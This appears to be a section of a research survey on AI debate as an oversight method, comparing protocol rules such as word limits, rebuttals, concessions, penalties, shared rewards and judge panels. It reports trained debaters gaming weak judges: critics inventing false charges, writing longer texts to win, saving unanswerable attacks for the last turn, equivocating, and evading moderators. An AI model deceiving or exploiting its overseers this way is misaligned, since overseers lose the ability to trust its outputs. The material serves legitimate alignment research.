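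Some formats forbid concession. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* instructs each debater, "You are not allowed to concede or abandon your assigned statement." Zero concessions then show only that the debaters followed their instructions. Researchers can still check whether replies answer objections and whether quotations are genuine. They can also adapt the dependence test by assigning a debater the true statement in one debate and the false one in another, then comparing the evidence it offers.

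The rater can also introduce error. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites earlier findings that model judges tend to favour longer texts, their own writing and answers in a particular position. A rater with these biases might rate a late critic as fairer because it writes more, or because both models come from the same family. The problem is worse if the rater shares the training judge's weaknesses, since the tactics the critic learned for persuading the judge may also work on the rater. Researchers should use a different model as the rater and hide which checkpoint wrote each text.

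People can check a sample of the ratings, but their overall impressions are also unreliable. In Robinson and colleagues' study, readers agreed only slightly about which speaker was more persuasive, scoring 0.188 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Readers should agree more easily on narrower questions, such as whether a quotation appears in the solution or whether turn 6 answers turn 5, than on whether a critic was hostile.

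## Which rules of the protocol slow the shift

Developers who find signs of a quarrel in their transcripts can change the rules of the debate and train again. Few experiments have varied one rule at a time, and most of those measured accuracy, so readers often have to infer how a rule affects the way debaters argue.

### Limits on length

Irving and colleagues limited debaters to short statements in their 2018 proposal. In the DeepMind runs, a length limit was essential because the judge favoured long texts. Without one, the critic wrote more and more until it won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words on critiques and rebuttals, and penalised every word over the limit. Training went much the same way under all three, and the proposers reached similar peak accuracy.

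A word limit removes one way of exploiting the judge, but it doesn't reward honesty. A critic with only 50 words has to choose its most convincing objection, which may be false. At 150 words, the critics became more aggressive, used bold type and occasionally dominated the debates, although the proposer's accuracy held steady.

The limit also leaves less room to explain a subtle error, which Kenton and colleagues regard as its main drawback. The limit may hurt the proposer too, because a false charge is often shorter than its refutation. A critic can write "the proposer misread the problem" in five words, but the proposer may need fifty to show that it didn't.

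Limits on how the proposer could write out its solutions did more harm than good. In a version without a critic, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to write numbered steps, each with a character limit, so that the judge could check them one by one. Accuracy peaked lower than with free-form solutions and then fell faster.

Short arguments also tend to be ambiguous. In late 2019, a team at OpenAI ran debates between people about physics puzzles, with one debater defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside it, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air together, and the debater switched between the two depending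 on which step the honest debater attacked. The honest debater had about 250 characters per argument and struggled to explain the switch. The judge couldn't simply penalise ambiguity, because honest debaters were also ambiguous at that length.

Barnes and colleagues responded with cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has not seen the later objections, so it can't adjust its answer to avoid them. When the debaters are models, developers can create the copy by running the opponent again on the earlier transcript. If the copies all say that "the iceberg" means the ice alone, the honest debater knows which step to attack. If they disagree, it can show the judge the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes little of the judge's time. The team found cross-examination promising in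 practice, though they thought a sufficiently evasive debater might still defeat it.

### A reply for the proposer

In the main DeepMind debates, the proposer had no chance to answer a false charge. A rebuttal turn should make bluffing less effective, because the proposer can point out the bluff before the judge votes.

The rebuttal helped when the judge was weak. The weakened DeepMind judge's verdicts stayed more reliable, and the proposer became almost as accurate as in two-turn debates before the standard judge. The verdicts still deteriorated about as fast as the standard judge's did without a rebuttal, but from a lower starting point. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, the rebuttal did not help, since that judge's verdicts already stayed fairly reliable without it.

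The extra turn also takes training away from the proposer's solutions. Kenton and colleagues picked one turn at random to train in each debate, so the solutions got about a third of the training in the three-turn version, compared with half in the two-turn version.

Arcadia Alignment found that a rebuttal helps on some tasks and hurts on others. When the researchers selected the proposer's best drafts instead of training it, a rebuttal raised accuracy on programming problems and abstract puzzles. On mathematical proofs written for the proof checker Lean, a rebuttal lowered accuracy and the proposer won more often, apparently because the rebuttal helped it defend bad proofs. The main analysis covered only 28 questions, so the difference between tasks needs testing on a larger set.

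### The last word

The Qwen critic's back-stab worked because nobody could reply to its final turn. The Qwen team has suggested having both debaters write their closing statements at the same time, without seeing each other's, but has not reported testing this.

Barnes and colleagues adopted simultaneous turns because they worried that whoever spoke first or last would have an advantage. The debaters in Carro and colleagues' *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also wrote simultaneously, because earlier work had found that judges could favour the second speaker. Each debate appeared in two versions, with the order of the arguments swapped.

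If both debaters gave their closing statements simultaneously, the critic couldn't tailor its last attack to a proposer who can no longer respond. But the critic could still save a false charge for its closing statement, when the proposer couldn't answer it. Developers would also need to ban new charges then, and someone would have to judge whether a charge was new or an old one reworded.

### Concessions and draws

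Many protocols forbid debaters to give up. Carro and colleagues told their debaters never to concede or abandon the assigned statement, and to keep arguing from an assigned general belief even if it conflicted with the models' prior knowledge. They did this because models trained to be truthful might otherwise settle on the same position and express it in different words, which would leave the judge with nothing to decide.

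The ban removes the retraction that Krabbe considers essential to a successful persuasion dialogue. A debater who has lost the argument but can't say so has to keep talking, and may only be able to repeat itself or make things up. Carro and colleagues' debaters could still grant smaller points, since the ban covered only the assigned statement, but the game didn't reward them for it.

Allowing concessions is not enough either. The DeepMind critic's default instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it learned in training to stop doing so. The proposer had no permission to concede in its rebuttal, where the prompt told it to "try your hardest to argue against Bob's critique", whether or not the critique was right.

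An honest retraction can also make the judge trust a debater less. Arcadia Alignment turned off its debaters' private reasoning to save money, so critics often raised several objections and realised that each was mistaken before they found a real error. By then the judge had reason to distrust them. Private reasoning lets a critic discard its bad objections before anyone else reads them.

Barnes and colleagues designed a rule that gives debaters a reason to concede. After both sides have raised objections, each debater must cede or challenge each objection to its own argument. A ceded objection becomes part of the argument, and the debate can continue. If the debater challenges an objection, the next round may be about that objection alone, and whoever wins that round wins the debate. A debater therefore risks losing the debate by challenging a correct objection, but may still win after ceding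 it if the rest of the argument survives.

In one example, a dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The dispute narrows to the primes up to 10, and then to those between 5 and 10, where the debater claims there are two. That would be true if the range included 5, but then 5 would be counted twice in the total. Under cross-examination, the debater has already said that the range starts above 5, which leaves only 7. The judge has to decide a question about a few numbers instead of which debater sounded better overall.

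Barnes and colleagues developed the rule with human debaters, so its effect on training is unknown. The closest evidence from training comes from Kenton and colleagues, who report briefly that preliminary debates that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic, and sometimes did worse.

One possible explanation is that draws make the rewards for correct and wrong solutions more similar. Suppose that correct solutions win 80% of the time and wrong ones 30%, so their average rewards differ by 0.5. If half of the debates of each kind end in a draw worth 0.5 to each side, the averages become 0.65 and 0.40. This halves the difference to 0.25, which also halves the proposer's incentive to be right.

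A draw also gives the judge less information than a concession. A critic that says "the count of 20 is correct, but the subtraction is wrong" tells the judge where to look, while a draw shows only that the debaters have stopped arguing. The DeepMind result is therefore evidence against draws, but it doesn't show that rewarding debaters for conceding specific points would fail.

### Penalties for spurious critiques

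The Qwen team has also suggested a large penalty for any critic whose critique the proposer can show to be spurious. It has not reported a test of this either.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a spurious critique of a correct solution wins 30% of the time and that the judge recognises it as spurious 40% of the time. If the critic earns 1 for a win and receives a penalty of P whenever the judge does so, its average reward is 0.3 − 0.4P. That average is negative for any penalty above 0.75.

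As the critic learns to hide its tricks, however, the judge may catch only 10% of them, and the penalty then has to exceed 3. Penalties that large can deter honest critics. At a penalty of 3, a sound critique that wins 80% of the time, but that the judge wrongly labels spurious 30% of the time, would earn an average of 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1. The rule works only if the judge is good at telling sound critiques from spurious ones, so it fails with the weak judges that need it most.

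The penalty would also give the proposer a reason to call every critique spurious. The DeepMind proposer was already accusing its critic in its rebuttals without any extra reward. Developers could limit the penalty to offences that a program can verify, such as an invented quotation. That would leave false claims about the mathematics unpunished, but the judge would not have to identify the offence.

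The Qwen team worries that fixing one failure will only expose a subtler one. A more drastic remedy is to leave the critic untrained, or frozen, so that it can't learn to quarrel. In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, adding a critic often helped, but selecting its most effective critiques brought no clear further gain. In the DeepMind runs, frozen critics did no better than no critic. The results may differ because reinforcement learning puts much more pressure on the proposer than choosing among ten or twenty drafts does, giving the proposer more opportunity to learn how to get past a critic that never changes.

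### Shared rewards

Developers could also stop rewarding the debaters for defeating each other. Chen and colleagues define a collaborative game that rewards each debater for the information its message adds about the true answer. A debater would then gain nothing by inventing an error and lose nothing by admitting that its opponent was right.

Cooperative debaters may agree too soon. In Chen and colleagues' own consensus-seeking debates, the debaters settled disagreements largely without regard to which side was correct. The researchers also prove that an ideal judge can never do better with only the agreed parts of a debate than with the full transcript, and does strictly worse if the parts the debaters dropped would sometimes have changed the verdict.

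Chen and colleagues reply that cooperation doesn't require consensus. Their collaborative debaters still defend opposite answers, and the judge sees all their disagreements. Under the instructions, each debater must find two to four checks that could settle the question and apply them to both sides. Each must also state the opponent's strongest correct point and either accept it or explain its limits. Debaters who follow these instructions make the concessions that a persuasion dialogue needs, but still look for faults in each other's arguments.

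The prompted debaters mostly behaved as intended. An independent rater checked claims from debates in which the models had initially disagreed, and found the largest share of supported claims in the collaborative transcripts and the largest share of contradicted claims in the competitive ones. Over ten runs with each of four pairings, collaboration also scored 12 to 37 points higher than competition, but only 0.6 to 2.6 points higher than consensus-seeking.

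The comparison was not quite fair, because models in the collaborative version skipped the debate when they already agreed, while those in the competitive version debated every case. Adding the same rule to the competitive version raised its scores, but they stayed below the collaborative scores for every pairing.

The reply is less convincing for training than for prompting, because developers without an answer key can't directly reward a debater for informing the judge. They could instead reward both debaters for making the judge confident, but that would encourage the collusion that Irving and colleagues feared. Even with an answer key, a critic that DeepMind rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth learned only slowly.

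### Stronger judges

A better judge makes quarrelling less likely to win, even if the debaters' rewards stay the same. *When does debate help a weak judge?* attributes the mixed results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* to a capability threshold that the judge has to reach. The judges above it were Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-35B, each paired with a stronger debater from the same family. A judge can be weaker than the debaters and still do its job, as long as it can follow and check what they say. Developers can't always get such a judge, because debate is meant for tasks that are hard to supervise.

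### Panels of judges

A panel of judges might help because a trick that fools one judge may not fool the others. If three judges each err 30% of the time, the majority errs 21.6% of the time when their errors are independent, but as often as a single judge when they all make the same mistakes. The eight votes that Kenton and colleagues took came from one model, so they reduced random errors but not the systematic ones that debaters learn to exploit.

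Carro and colleagues tested panels of judges on questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the safety of mirror life, which would be built from mirror images of life's usual molecules. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, over three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards. The researchers recruited people so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic, and they used prompts to give some of the model judges a false belief.

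| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate | Statistically significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| Group of people, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | Yes |
| Group of people, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2, no belief supplied | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no belief supplied | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | No |
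| Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, majority vote | 52.5% | 56.3% | No |

Voting helped people, but even in the best human result, they chose wrongly between two statements about a third of the time. Discussion after the debate did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards.

Discussion was riskier for identical models. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority tended to give in, and those who were right did so more often than those who were wrong. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed different models, but slightly lowered it in panels of seven identical models. The mixed panels also had different personas in their prompts, so it is unclear whether the models or the personas made the difference.

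Weighting votes by confidence works better with human judges than with model judges. When Carro and colleagues kept only human verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 74.0%. The models' confidence depended more on whether an answer fitted the belief in their prompt than on whether it was correct. A debater who learned to exploit such a belief would therefore win votes that counted for more.

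These experiments measured accuracy and confidence, not how the debaters argued, and no debater was trained against a panel. A mixed panel could plausibly slow the shift to quarrelling, because a debater would need tricks that worked on several kinds of judge. A panel made up of copies of the same judge is much less likely to help, since one trick could win every vote.

### Remedies from argumentation theory

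People who notice that a discussion is going wrong can say so, as Michael Wilson did in the Canadian parliament when he asked to return to the subject of the sales tax. A rebuttal lets an AI proposer do the same, but the complaint is useful only if the judge can check it. The judge can easily verify "That quotation is not in my solution", while "my opponent is dishonest" may just continue the quarrel.

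People can also pause an argument to discuss its rules, and argumentation theorists call that discussion a metadialogue. Socrates and Protagoras broke off their argument to negotiate how Protagoras should answer questions. Two AI debaters could hold such a discussion, but each would have a reason to propose rules that helped it win. The developers are better placed to reconsider the rules between training runs, as they did when they introduced word limits. Wells and Reed's rule that a speaker must request a shift is easier to use within a debate.

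A third remedy is a moderator, like the guests who agreed to call Protagoras back if he strayed. *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (2026) includes a protocol in which a model partly fills this role by scoring the debaters. Its scores influence who speaks first and can silence a speaker for a turn. But the model also chooses between two drafts of every contribution, so the debaters' texts have already been selected by the moderator's own standards. The researchers checked its judgement on five pairs of comments, one relevant to the topic and one irrelevant. They call this a minimal test, and it would not show whether the model can recognise an invented error that is relevant to the topic.

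Ma and colleagues' fair judge also acted partly as a moderator, and although the debaters became calmer, their accuracy on the search questions halved. Developers could reduce the risk of losing accuracy by giving the moderator no say in the verdict and limiting it to narrower duties, such as sending back a turn that contains a false quotation or ignores an objection. A simple program can check quotations, but the moderator has to understand the mathematics to recognise an evasive answer to a mathematical objection. Debaters will learn in training to use whatever evasions the moderator misses.
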